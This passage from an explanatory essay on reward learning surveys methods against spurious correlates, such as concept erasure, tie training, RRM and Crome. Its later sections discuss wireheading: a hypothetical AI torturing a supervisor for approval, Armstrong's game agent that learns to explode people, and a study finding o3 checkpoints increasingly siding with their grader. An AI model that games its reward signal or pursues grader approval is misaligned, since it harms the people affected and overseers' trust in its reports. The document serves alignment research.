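Even the smallest edit that erases a byproduct can remove a lot that people value. If a representation consisted only of $V$ and $S$, using LEACE to erase $S$ would turn the entry for $V$ into $V - 0.9\,S$, which has 19% of $V$'s original variance. LEACE enforces zero correlation across all the data, so it has the same fault.

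In one test, the researchers erased gender from the representations of short biographies produced by BERT, an early language model. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted people's professions from these representations fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gender gap, a measure of how differently it recognised men's and women's professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased representations, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gender gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two-thirds of the improvement. The retrained classifier still treated men and women differently even though no linear classifier could detect gender in the representations overall.

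He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that something like this has to happen. In their privacy example, a hospital wants to share representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs, without revealing which patients had a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. In their dataset, 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

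Suppose a linear score averages $d$ points higher for collapsed lungs than for other lungs, both among patients with tubes and among those without. If the score depended only on the diagnosis, images with a tube would average $0.88\,d$ and the others $0.11\,d$, a difference of $0.77\,d$. Erasure forces this difference to be zero, so images with a tube must score $0.77\,d$ lower, on average, than images without a tube that have the same diagnosis. A collapsed lung with a tube then averages only $0.23\,d$ more than an uncollapsed lung without one. The tube counts against the diagnosis, just as tax counted against Ann's operation.

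He and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this conflict. If the tube and the diagnosis are associated, a representation that hides the tube from linear classifiers both overall and within each diagnosis must also lose all linear information about the diagnosis. They recommend hiding the tube only within each diagnosis, and adapt LEACE to do so. The table shows each classifier's chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing.

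| | Original | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube among images with the same diagnosis, best classifier | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Ordinary LEACE damaged linear detection of collapsed lungs much more and hid the tube no better. The last row shows that neither method hid the tube well. Both methods' guarantees apply only to linear classifiers, and a small neural network could still find the tube. A reward model built on such representations could also find it if the model had more than a single linear layer.

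Erasure within each diagnosis needs labels for both the tube and the diagnosis, and enough images where one appears without the other. Only 170 of the 19,237 images showed a tube without a collapsed lung. If there had been none, as with the red doors in the training maze, the data would not have distinguished the tube's direction from the diagnosis among patients with tubes. Across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, the adapted method helped mainly where the two attributes were strongly associated.

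### Erasing during training

If an engineer erases a concept from a finished model, the rest of the model may not work well without it. The alternative is *concept ablation* during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. The engineer finds the direction that represents a byproduct and removes it from the network's internal activity at every training step. Relying more on that direction then can't improve the model's results, so training doesn't reinforce its use.

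*LEACE* suggests this as future work and describes a way to erase a concept from every layer of a network. The engineer has to start at the first layer and work forwards, because each erasure changes what the later layers receive. As a test, the researchers erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from several language models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this raised the average error in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69, so the damage came from losing part-of-speech information, which a model needs to write grammatically. An older erasure method raised the error to 3.24, which shows that a careless edit can make a concept look much more important than it is.

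The paper leaves open whether training could get around the erasure by representing the concept non-linearly. The retrained profession classifier gives some reason to worry, since it recovered much of the gender gap using only linear weights, and a full network has many more ways to find stand-ins for the erased concept. Someone also has to know which byproduct to look for and find its direction before training starts.

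### Splitting the representation in two

Choosing what to erase is hard, so some researchers let training sort the features itself. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* introduced a reward model called CausalRM, which divides the representation of each answer into a "causal" and a "non-causal" part. Several things shape the division during training:

- The model computes the reward from the causal part alone.
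- It pays a penalty for information that it keeps in the causal part.
- A separate predictor tries to guess people's preferences from the non-causal part, and training adjusts the division to make it fail.
- A decoder has to reconstruct the original representation from both parts together, so the model can't simply discard what it doesn't use.

CausalRM can remove a byproduct without anyone having to name it. On maths problems from sources outside the training data, it picked the better answer 85.6% of the time, compared with 83.0% for a standard reward model. On unfamiliar dialogues, the figures were 62.3% and 59.7%. Language models trained to score highly with CausalRM solved 89.6% of the unfamiliar maths problems, compared with 83.1% for those trained with the standard model. CausalRM's average reward hardly varied with the length of an answer.

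The researchers also added a byproduct to the training data by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, they put it before 30% of each. On test dialogues of the same kind as the training data, the standard model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than after training on clean data, while CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower.

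This is a good result, but the training objective doesn't explain it well. The objective sorts features by whether they predict people's choices, and a byproduct can predict those choices very well. In the altered training data, when only one of two answers had the phrase, it was the preferred one about 94% of the time. The phrase would therefore be very useful to the separate predictor, so training should push it out of the non-causal part. Training should also keep it in the causal part, since it predicts a great deal and takes little information to record. Part of the benefit probably comes from the penalty on information, because InfoRM, an earlier reward model with a similar penalty but no division into parts, lost only 4.0 points. But the method can't guarantee that the features in the "causal" part are causal. If people's choices in the surgery data followed tax payments closely enough,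 the objective would favor putting tax in that part.

### Penalising known shortcuts

If people can name the byproducts, they can penalize a reward model for relying on them. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) does this for several byproducts at once with a method called PRISM. PRISM uses simple rules to measure the length of each answer and the variety of its words, and a language model to rate qualities such as sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness from 0 to 10.

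PRISM changes ordinary reward-model training in two ways. One is to ask for a slightly larger gap between the scores of two answers when they are alike in the measured features, which gives such pairs a little more influence. This makes sense, because the measured features can't explain why people preferred one of those answers. The other is to add the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_j \mathrm{Corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2,$$

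where $r$ is the reward, $\Phi_j$ is a measured feature and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The model computes the correlations over each batch of training answers.

This penalty pushes the model toward zero correlation with each listed feature across all answers, even when a feature correlates with quality. Helpfulness is one of these features, although it is one of the main things people want from an answer. If the helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.9 with true quality, a model that reached zero correlation with them would have the same problem as the AI that took points off for tax.

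PRISM nevertheless scored 87.8% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 83.6% for ordinary training of a model of the same size. The penalty was probably too weak to do much harm. Its strength never exceeded 0.1 and ended at 0.06, so by the end even a perfect correlation with one feature would add only 0.06 to the loss, while guessing on a preference pair gives a loss of about 0.69. The gain from naming shortcuts also looks smaller when PRISM is compared with GRM, a more general method that regularises the model's internal representations and scored 87.0%.

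The results on RM-Bench, a test with subtle differences in style and content, were more mixed. PRISM had the highest average of the models compared, at 71.0%, but on the hardest level it scored 46.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing and behind another model's 53.0%. Ye and colleagues also report that PRISM's rewards on this benchmark were almost uncorrelated with length, tone or sycophancy, whereas an ordinary reward model's rewards correlated strongly with length. Such low correlations are the right result only if these features are unrelated to quality in this test.

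Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their method benefits from knowing the shortcuts in advance, and suggest detecting new ones automatically. That would find more shortcuts, but a penalty on overall correlation would still count length against answers that are long because they are thorough. To penalise sensitivity to length itself, developers would need to compare answers that differ only in length.

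## Can better-chosen examples break the correlation?

Developers can put comparisons of this kind into the training data. This changes only the examples, not the learner, its inputs or the training method. Adding more examples like the existing ones isn't enough. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) found that, in simulated robot tasks, ordinary reward models soon stopped improving as the number of comparisons grew.

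### Pairs in which the better outcome has less of the byproduct

To stop a reward model from favouring long answers, a developer can add *aimed pairs*, in which the better answer is the shorter one. For the surgical AI, these would be pairs in which the patient who fared better paid less tax.

In an earlier example, the better answer led by 1 or 3 on the valued feature and always by 1 on the byproduct, and the straight-line formula put all the weight on the byproduct. Suppose the developer now replaces some of these pairs with aimed ones, which have the same leads on the valued feature but a lead of −1 on the byproduct. The formula gives these weights, in units of $2/\beta$:

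| Share of aimed pairs | Weight on the valued feature | Weight on the byproduct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.375 | −0.125 |

With 75% aimed pairs, the reward model penalizes length. If one answer is better by 1 but longer by 4, the model scores the worse one higher, since $0.375 - 4 \times 0.125$ is negative. The right share of aimed pairs also depends on the size of the differences. If the better answer in each aimed pair were shorter by 2, a third of the data would be enough, and half would already be too much. The developer therefore has to know what the byproduct is, here length, and measure how much of it each answer has.

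Training on aimed pairs always lowers the byproduct's weight, so it can push the weight below zero. Once the weight reaches zero, lowering it further still reduces the loss because it widens the better answer's lead.

When a correlate is harmful, though, people want the AI to be averse to it. If two patients fared equally well except that one developed dementia, the hospital should label the other patient's outcome as better. Pairs like this teach the AI to count dementia against an outcome.

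### Ties with balanced labels

Moya and colleagues propose *tie training*, a method for handling harmless byproducts without overshooting. Developers mix the ordinary pairs with ties, which are pairs whose members are equally good but differ in their byproducts. They label each tie by coin toss and train as usual, with the same loss. Instead of tossing a coin, they can include each tie twice, once with each label.

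Suppose the members of a tie have the same valued features and differ by $d$ in one byproduct, whose weight is $w_S$. The reward model's lead for the first member is $m = \beta\,w_S\,d$. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

and its slope with respect to the byproduct's weight is

$$\beta\,d\,\big(\sigma(m) - \tfrac12\big).$$

The weights on valued features don't appear in $m$, so training on the tie doesn't change them. The slope for the byproduct is zero only when $m = 0$, meaning the reward model scores the two members equally. Training lowers $w_S$ if it is positive and raises it if it is negative.

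Coin-toss labels reduce the model's preference for length, because a wrong prediction changes the weight more than a right one. Suppose the model favours the longer answer with $m = 2$, so it gives that answer an 88% chance of winning. If the longer answer gets the winning label, training raises the weight on length with a strength of 0.12. If the shorter answer gets it, training lowers the weight with a strength of 0.88. On average, training lowers the weight with a strength of 0.38. At $m = 0$ both strengths are 0.5, so they cancel.

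When the leads are small, adding ties has the same effect as adding a ridge penalty on the byproduct alone. This moves weight from the byproduct to the valued feature, which the ordinary penalty on both features does not do. The data must also include ordinary pairs, because ties contain no information about whether accuracy is good or bad.

### How much the weight shrinks

Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, $\lambda_0$ the average squared difference in each byproduct among those pairs, and $\sigma^2$ the same average among the ties. Moya and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and small leads,

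$$\frac{\text{byproduct weight with ties}}{\text{byproduct weight without ties}} \;\le\; \frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma^2}.$$

If 75% of the pairs are ordinary and $\sigma^2$ is five times $\lambda_0$, the bound is

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 5} = 0.375.$$

Their proof needs an extra assumption about how ties interact with the correlations in the ordinary pairs. With only one byproduct, solving the equations directly shows that the assumption is unnecessary and that the weight often shrinks further. The exact ratio has the same form as the bound, but with $\lambda_0$ replaced by

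$$\lambda_0 - \frac{\Sigma_{cs}^2}{\Sigma_{cc}},$$

which is the part of the byproduct differences that the valued feature can't predict. In the example with leads of 1 and 3, this part is only 0.2, so the same mixture of pairs would reduce the byproduct's weight from 1 to about 0.11. The weight on the valued feature would rise from 0 to about 0.36.

How people obtain the ties also matters. In the noisy regression from earlier, the learner had only a noisy measurement of the valued feature, and gave it a weight of 0.16 against 0.76 for the byproduct. Suppose perfect judges pick out the equally good pairs from ordinary pairs of outcomes. The outcomes in such a pair differ in the noise as well as the byproduct, so their measurements of the valued feature differ even though the true values are equal. Training on these ties therefore shrinks both weights. If the features are Gaussian and the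 ties make up a quarter of the data, the weights fall to about 0.15 and 0.72. Their ratio stays the same, so the learner would still rank all outcomes in the same order.

The result is better if someone creates the tie by taking a single outcome and editing only its byproduct. Both members of the tie then have the same noise, so the noise creates no false difference between them. With edits large enough to give the variance ratio of 5, the weights become about 0.41 and 0.20.

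The members of a tie don't have to be exactly equal in the valued features. In a test with linear models, Moya and colleagues used ties with an average squared difference of 0.1 in each valued feature and 5 in each byproduct. Reliance on the byproducts still fell almost as predicted.

When two answers are nearly equal, developers could have judges pick the slightly better one instead of choosing by coin toss, and train on that verdict. But this takes more work, and judges are most likely to be swayed by length when the answers are close in quality. If they mostly picked the longer answer, the new pairs would strengthen the preference for length, whereas a coin toss favours neither answer.

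Ties can also reduce reliance on byproducts that nobody has thought of, as long as some of the tied answers differ in how much of those byproducts they have. A developer can't do this deliberately with aimed pairs, because aiming a pair requires knowing which answer has less of the byproduct.

### Tests on a neural network and a language model

Moya and colleagues tested ties on the neural network that had scored about 25% when they reversed the correlations, however many ordinary pairs it trained on. They made each tie by copying an example and reversing all its byproducts. When ties made up a quarter of the training data, accuracy under reversed correlations rose to about 70%, and performance on ordinary cases didn't suffer. The network still used the byproducts, though. Its accuracy was about 0.45 higher when they agreed with quality than when they conflicted with it, down from a gap of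 about 0.7.

Their other experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about one billion parameters, which had to choose the better of two hotels for a traveller. A hotel's true quality depended on factors such as price, star rating and distance from where the traveller needed to be. Its description also included byproducts such as the street number, the age of the building and the size of the lobby, which correlated almost perfectly with quality in training. The researchers then tested the model with this correlation kept, removed or reversed. Ties made up 30% of the data in both versions of tie training.

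| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties that differ little in byproducts | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With ties that differ strongly in byproducts | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The models with ties trained on more pairs, but that can't explain the difference between the two kinds of tie, since both versions trained on the same number. The byproducts probably still had some influence, because a model that ignored them completely should score about the same in all three tests, unless some tests are harder than others.

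A few ties gave much of the benefit. In a separate series of runs, accuracy under reversed correlations rose by 11.4 percentage points when ties made up 10% of the data, and by 22.3 points when they made up half.

All the data in these experiments are synthetic. The researchers invented the hotels, decided what made them good and knew every byproduct. The tests therefore show that tie training works when people can make good ties, but not how easy good ties are to make for real conversations.

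### Choosing the most useful ties

If a model already scores both members of a tie equally, training on that tie changes nothing. In *Selective Tie Learning*, published in October 2026, Moya and colleagues use this to benefit more from fewer ties. They first train a model on ordinary pairs alone and use it to score both members of every available tie. They keep the ties with the largest gap between the two scores, and train a new model on the ordinary pairs and those ties.

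A more exact method would calculate how much each tie reduces reliance on the byproducts. That requires the slope of the loss for each tie and an estimate of how the other weights would adjust, which is expensive for a large model. The gap $m$ takes only a single pass through the model for each answer. Moya and colleagues prove that if the byproduct differences follow a suitable Gaussian distribution, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

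$$m\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right).$$

A tie with a gap of 2 is then worth about 76 times as much as one with a gap of 0.2. This result holds only for small changes in training, because training on one tie also reduces the gap on similar ties.

In a linear model, 100 selected ties did as well as about 300 random ones. In a new version of the hotel test, 500 selected ties gave 92.1% accuracy when the correlations were reversed, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. The researchers also added emojis to real answers from a safety dataset, usually giving the safe answer more of them. They made ties by deleting all the emojis from a copy of the safe answer. When they reversed the pattern in the test, the model preferred the safe answer 68.4% of the time after training on 500 selected ties, and 59.3% after training on 500 random ones. The advantage of selected ties shrank as they used more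 of the available ties, and disappeared when they used them all.

The ties in these experiments were equal by construction. If human judges had labelled the ties instead, some pairs would really have a better and a worse member, and a good model might show a large gap on exactly those pairs. Selecting by the gap would then tend to pick the judges' mistakes, and training on them would weaken the model's preference for quality, so someone would have to recheck the selected ties.

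### Answers to other questions

Ties are easier to produce if developers reuse answers they already have. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) pair each question with answers to other questions. An answer on the right topic beats one on the wrong topic, and two answers on the wrong topic count as a tie, so long, neatly formatted answers lose as well as win. In the original data, around 60% of the winning answers were longer than the losing ones. The expanded data were much more balanced.

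This produces 14 new pairs for every original one, most of them too easy to teach the model anything. The researchers therefore looked at half of the new pairs and kept those on which an ordinary reward model was clearly wrong or unsure. The dataset still grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. Accuracy on the RewardBench test rose from 80.6% to 84.2%; it rose 14 points on difficult conversations but fell 4 points on reasoning. A language model trained with the new reward model wrote answers averaging 1,723 characters, down from 2,416. Its length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%.

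The win rate was still 51.7% without the ties, so most of the gain came from the pairs that compared an answer on the right topic with one on the wrong topic.

The method suits byproducts that a reader could notice without seeing the question, such as length or bold type. It is less suited to sycophancy, because an answer to someone else's question rarely agrees or disagrees with what this user said.

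### Naming the valued features

Crome, a method by Srivastava and colleagues, uses a language model to identify the qualities that make an answer to a given question good, such as factual accuracy, rather than listing byproducts. The language model then rewrites answers to make one of these qualities better or worse while changing as little else as possible, so the developers know which version should be preferred.

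Valued features should be easier to list than byproducts because there are usually far fewer of them. In a simplified mathematical model, Srivastava and colleagues show that the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of byproducts. They assume that improving a valued feature doesn't change any byproduct, but it often does. For example, a more thorough answer is usually longer. Crome deals with this by also placing the original and rewritten answers under an unrelated question and labelling them a tie. Thoroughness doesn't matter there, but the answers still differ in length, so training on the tie discourages the reward model from rewarding length.

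The researchers compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, training all three from the same 9-billion-parameter language model. The table gives each model's accuracy on RewardBench.

| | Average | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

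With a different starting model, Crome's average lead over RRM was only 1.1 points. On a test that rewords answers or adds irrelevant text without changing their meaning, Crome did better than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Some of its success might come from the knowledge of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the language model that wrote the new answers. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B-IT wrote them instead, Crome's average fell to 85.2%, still above RRM's 82.5%.

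Crome can handle harmful correlates too. A hospital could put freedom from dementia on the list of valued features and compare each patient's record with a copy in which the patient develops dementia. But the reward model depends on the list being right. If the hospital left freedom from pain off the list, nothing in the new pairs would teach the AI to prevent pain.

A related approach is to ask people why they made their choices. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* uses these reasons to direct the reward towards the features that people mention. Since asking for a reason every time can be expensive, the paper also tests collecting reasons for only a quarter or half of the pairs.

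### Searching for a reward model's mistakes

Developers can also look for examples that the reward model already gets wrong. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, a method that uses the reward model to guide this search. A language model that normally writes good answers proposes several likely next words, and REFORM picks one that lowers the reward. Repeating this produces answers that should be good but get a low score. To find bad answers that get a high score, REFORM uses another language model, trained on reversed preferences, and picks words that raise the reward.

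They do this only for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently, because earlier work suggested that these pairs influence the model most. They then add the new answers that the model ranks wrongly to the training data, with the correct labels, and retrain it.

REFORM adds far less data than RRM. It expanded one dataset from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, while RRM expanded it to 340,296. Reward models retrained with REFORM were generally more robust than RRM to extra words, repeated harmful phrases and misspellings in the answers, but slightly less robust to capital letters. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Each test had 512 pairs, so the drops are about three and nine pairs and could be due to chance.

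The labels depend on the assumption that the first language model writes good answers and the second writes bad ones. Pathmanathan and Huang used two other language models to check this, and suggest that people could review the new pairs. They acknowledge that the method can't find every mistake and doesn't explain the ones it finds. *DynaCF* (2026) offers a way to look for the explanation by rewriting the preferred answer to remove features such as formatting or wordiness, then measuring how much its lead over the other answer changes. A large change suggests that the reward model was relying on those features.

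### Who decides that two outcomes are equal?

Removing a correlation by adding data in which it is weaker can seem circular. If people can recognise equally good outcomes well enough to choose that data, they may already know most of what the AI was supposed to learn. The problem is most serious for a byproduct such as looking good to a judge, because the same judge may have to decide which outcomes are equally good.

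Elliott Thornley, who co-wrote both papers on tie training, accepts that the method doesn't make ties easier to recognise, but replies that it can still help when some judgements are better than others. If hasty judges label the ordinary pairs and a careful judge chooses the ties, training reduces the AI's reliance on whatever fools only the hasty judges, but it can't correct the careful judge's errors.

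Suppose hasty judges score an answer as $V + 0.5\,S$, where $V$ is its true quality and $S$ its length, and a careful judge scores it as $V + 0.2\,S$. When the careful judge calls two answers equal, one may be longer by 1 and worse by 0.2. A reward model with weights $w_V$ and $w_S$ is indifferent between them when

$$w_S - 0.2\,w_V = 0.$$

Ties like this therefore move the weight on length towards a fifth of the weight on quality, not all the way to zero. The ordinary pairs move it towards a half, so the result lies between the two. The more ties there are, the closer it gets to a fifth, which is the careful judge's value.

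This is a sensible way to use a small number of careful judgements. In the hotel test, about half of the largest gain came from ties that made up a tenth of the data, so a hospital might ask its best doctors to compare a few hundred cases and label the rest from a quick reading of the records. Some developers may already have suitable pairs. Pairs with similar scores were deleted from the dataset used for RRM because their labels were likely to be wrong, which wouldn't matter if a coin toss decided the label. Such pairs would still need to differ enough in their byproducts to avoid the problem in the noisy regression.

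If even the best doctors can't tell whether a patient has recovered or only looks recovered in the records, they can't choose examples that would teach an AI the difference.

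## What if the sign of success is itself a byproduct?

Every operation in the hospital's files counts as a success because someone recorded a sign of success, perhaps a low cell count, a tick on a form or a doctor's approval. Every positive example therefore includes such a sign. The AI can compare patients who recover and pay taxes with patients who recover without paying any, but it can't compare successes with and without the sign, because an outcome without it would never have become a positive example.

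An AI that treated the mark as its goal could succeed by changing the files. Researchers call this *wireheading*, which means getting reward by interfering with the signal instead of doing the work the signal is meant to measure. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) describe a system that short-circuits its reward signal as a rather extreme case of Goodhart's law.

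### An objection about shouting "Friendly!"

In an online discussion of this problem, participants imagined a supervisor who marks good examples by shouting "Friendly!" One of them objected that the shout causes the positive examples rather than merely correlating with them. An AI could therefore conclude that it should torture the supervisor into shouting, and this conclusion would fit all its training data. To rule it out, people would need negative examples of torture and of every other way to extract a shout.

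Another participant replied that the shout makes something a training example but doesn't make it friendly. If the AI understands that the shout only reports something else, and cares about that other thing, it has no reason to extort shouts. Similarly, in the surgery example, thanks stop being evidence of a cure once the hospital makes everyone say them. The objector wasn't persuaded, arguing that a clever system that gets a reward whenever someone presses a button will try to take the button. A system that learns to predict rewards should end up doing the same, because after successful training the predicted rewards match the actual ones.

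The reply describes what people would want the AI to understand, but the examples don't lead a learner to understand it. Suppose the supervisor judges 1,000 outcomes and mislabels a random 3% of them. If the AI can hear the shout, the rule "a success is whatever gets a shout" fits all 1,000 labels. The rule "a success is whatever is really friendly" gets about 30 wrong, and correcting those errors takes about 194 bits. A learner that looks for the shortest description of the labels will choose the shout rule.

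Removing the shout from the AI's inputs eliminates this easy rule, but an AI that knows enough about its supervisor can still predict when the supervisor would shout. Predicting the shout will fit the labels better than judging quality if the supervisor reliably mistakes well-presented results for good ones, but not if the supervisor's mistakes are random, since the AI can't predict those.

The participant who replied was relying on the AI's prior. Designers could build in the assumption that labels are evidence about a goal and not the goal itself. They would also have to tell the AI how supervisors make mistakes, and they couldn't tell from the labels alone whether their account was correct.

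### Smiling faces

Armstrong described a toy version of the problem in the AXRP interview. An AI gets pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them, and pictures of unsmiling people with the word "sad". At first it doesn't need to distinguish the expression from the word. Then it becomes able to change the text on the pictures it produces, and it makes pictures of unsmiling people with "happy" written on them.

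Armstrong proposes that the AI detect that the two features can now occur separately and keep both as candidates for its goal, as in the maze with the red door. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, remarked that it isn't obvious from the pictures which feature people want.

Armstrong is fairly optimistic about harder versions of this problem. Suppose an AI learns from videos of happy people, with videos of sad people as the lower-scoring examples. The usual fear is that it would fill the universe with videos. Armstrong accepts that the wireheading explanation always fits the training data best, because it fits perfectly. But he thinks an AI with a good model of the world would also find the explanation that real people are sometimes happy and sometimes sad, since this explains the videos far more easily than, say, the movements of Jupiter's moons would. If people could rule out the wireheading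 explanation, the next best one might be close to what they want. Armstrong calls this a strong belief that he hasn't proved. It also depends on whether someone can say what counts as wireheading, which is easy when the sign of success is a word written on a picture and harder when it is a doctor's approval.

### A game about saving people

Armstrong has also built a simple video game, *Humans*, in which an agent makes this kind of mistake and then partly corrects it. People fleeing danger enter the screen on the left, and the player has to get them off the right side. Obstacles block their way, and they soon die if they can't get out.

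The player has two commands. One makes the person furthest to the right drill through the obstacle in front of them. The other makes that person explode, which clears some obstacles but also kills the person and anyone nearby. Exploding people is almost never a good idea, so a large yellow frowning face appears to warn the player against it. Each time someone escapes, a yellow bar at the top of the screen grows to show the higher score. The best strategy is to drill whenever a person reaches an obstacle, and pressing the drill key constantly is almost as good.

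A human player recorded several good games. A network then learned to recognise successes from the ten frames before each escape and the ten after it. On recordings it hadn't trained on, it identified every escape and gave few false alarms. Armstrong then tested it on edited frames and found that it had mostly learned to detect the growing bar. It usually missed an escape if the bar didn't grow, and it often reported a success when the bar grew without an escape.

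This did no harm in the recordings, where the bar grew exactly when someone escaped. But the frowning face, which the designer had added to discourage explosions, put a large patch of yellow across the bar, and the network scored this higher than a real escape. So an agent trained on the network's scores learned to press the explosion key constantly and blew up the people one after another.

### Correcting the reward without asking anyone

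Armstrong's agent corrects itself without being told which features matter. It collects the frames that score highly when it plays and compares them with the successes in the human's recordings. To judge how different they are, it splits both sets into levels 0 to 9 and levels 10 to 19, which gives four groups of about 400 images. A classifier separated the agent's frames from the human's almost at once, but took longer to tell the two ranges of levels apart. The agent's supposed successes therefore differed from the human's more than the earlier levels differed from the later ones.

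As Armstrong points out, this doesn't prove that the agent has done anything wrong. It might have found a clever new way to save people. The agent could show someone both sets of frames and ask whether the new ones are real successes, but Armstrong wanted to see how far it could get alone.

The agent then trains a second reward model on the original recordings, adding its own suspicious frames as examples of failure. This second model gives the reward that would be right if the first one was wrong. An agent trained on the corrected reward pressed the drill key constantly and saved nearly everyone. Its high-scoring frames were also hard to distinguish from the human's, which suggests that the corrected reward fits the recordings better in practice.

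The agent still can't be certain which reward is right, so the last step is to act cautiously between the two. Suppose each strategy earns the following, with both rewards scaled to a maximum of 1 (the figures are invented):

| How the agent combines the rewards | Exploding people | Drilling |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reward only | 1 | 0.4 |
| Corrected reward only | 0 | 1 |
| Worse of the two | 0 | 0.4 |
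| Average, both equal | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Average, corrected reward counts double | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| Average, faulty reward counts double | 0.67 | 0.6 |

Drilling does reasonably well under both rewards, because the faulty reward also responds when people escape and the bar grows. Exploding people is worthless under the corrected reward. So an agent that prepares for the worse of the two rewards will drill.

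Armstrong's results followed the same pattern. Agents that prepared for the worst case, either frame by frame or over a whole game, saved almost everyone. Agents trained on an average weighted towards the corrected reward did nearly as well, while those trained on an average weighted towards the faulty reward did disastrously. Training on an equally weighted average was unstable and gave results in between.

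This method relabels anything sufficiently unfamiliar as a failure. The surgical laser and the acid both produce operations unlike the surgeons', so the method would wrongly reject the laser along with the acid. This rule didn't hurt the agent in the game because its only unfamiliar strategy was a bad one.

### What the correction left in place

A reader repeated the experiment and checked what the corrected reward model had learned. Its response to frames in which only the bar grew hardly changed, from 0.578 before the correction to 0.597 after. Its response to frames in which a person escaped but the bar stayed still was near zero before and after. The agent had stopped exploding people, but the reward model still used the bar as its measure of success. This held however many negative examples the reader used, up to the 720 in Armstrong's version.

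The reader's explanation is that the negative examples came from the agent's own games, where nobody ever escapes without the bar growing. The model could learn from them that a yellow face isn't a success, but not that an escape counts even if the bar doesn't grow. The correction is therefore safe only as long as the agent can't make the bar grow without anyone escaping. If it became able to draw on the screen, like the AI with the smiling faces, it could paint the bar yellow and let people die.

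Edited positive examples worked better. The reader took frames in which a person escaped, redrew them so that the bar stayed still, and labelled them as successes. As few as 40 of these raised the model's response to such frames above zero. They also cut its response to the bar alone from 0.516 to 0.191, even though no negative example showed the bar growing alone. Both changes held on levels the model hadn't trained on.

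To make these frames, the reader had to know that the bar was only a sign of success, separate it from the escape, and label each frame. The 40 frames break the link between escapes and the bar, but each one still has the label "success", the equivalent of the shout. No edited example can break the link between escapes and the label, because an example without a label wouldn't teach the model anything about its goal.

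### Language models and their graders

Companies train language models by having an automated *grader* score their answers, for instance by running tests on the code they write. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) investigates whether such models come to pursue the grader's approval instead of what their developers intended. The paper defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A model that has only learned a habit that scores well, such as writing long answers, isn't a reward-seeker by this definition.

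A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the models believed about the grader. They trained each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that described what the grader rewarded. They didn't put this information in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it there or recognise it as a test.

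Teaching the model only the grader's preference would not be enough. OpenAI explains that a model that learns the grader likes a certain style of code may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. So the documents also described an authority with the opposite preference, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. For each pair of authorities, the researchers trained two copies of the model and swapped the preferences in one of them.

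Let $f$ be one of two styles, such as double quotation marks rather than single ones. Let $R_1$ be how often the model uses $f$ when the documents say that the grader prefers it and the other authority doesn't, and $R_2$ how often it does so when the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

$$\Delta_f = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive value means the model agrees with the grader. Log odds are better here than percentages because a style that a model already uses 98% of the time can gain at most two percentage points.

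Højmark and colleagues first tried this on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please every time. On three other kinds of task, the model trained to please users appeared to slightly favour the grader. They attributed this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

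They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 kinds of coding task, later versions sided with the grader more often against each of the other authorities. This rise was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other.

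Another experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

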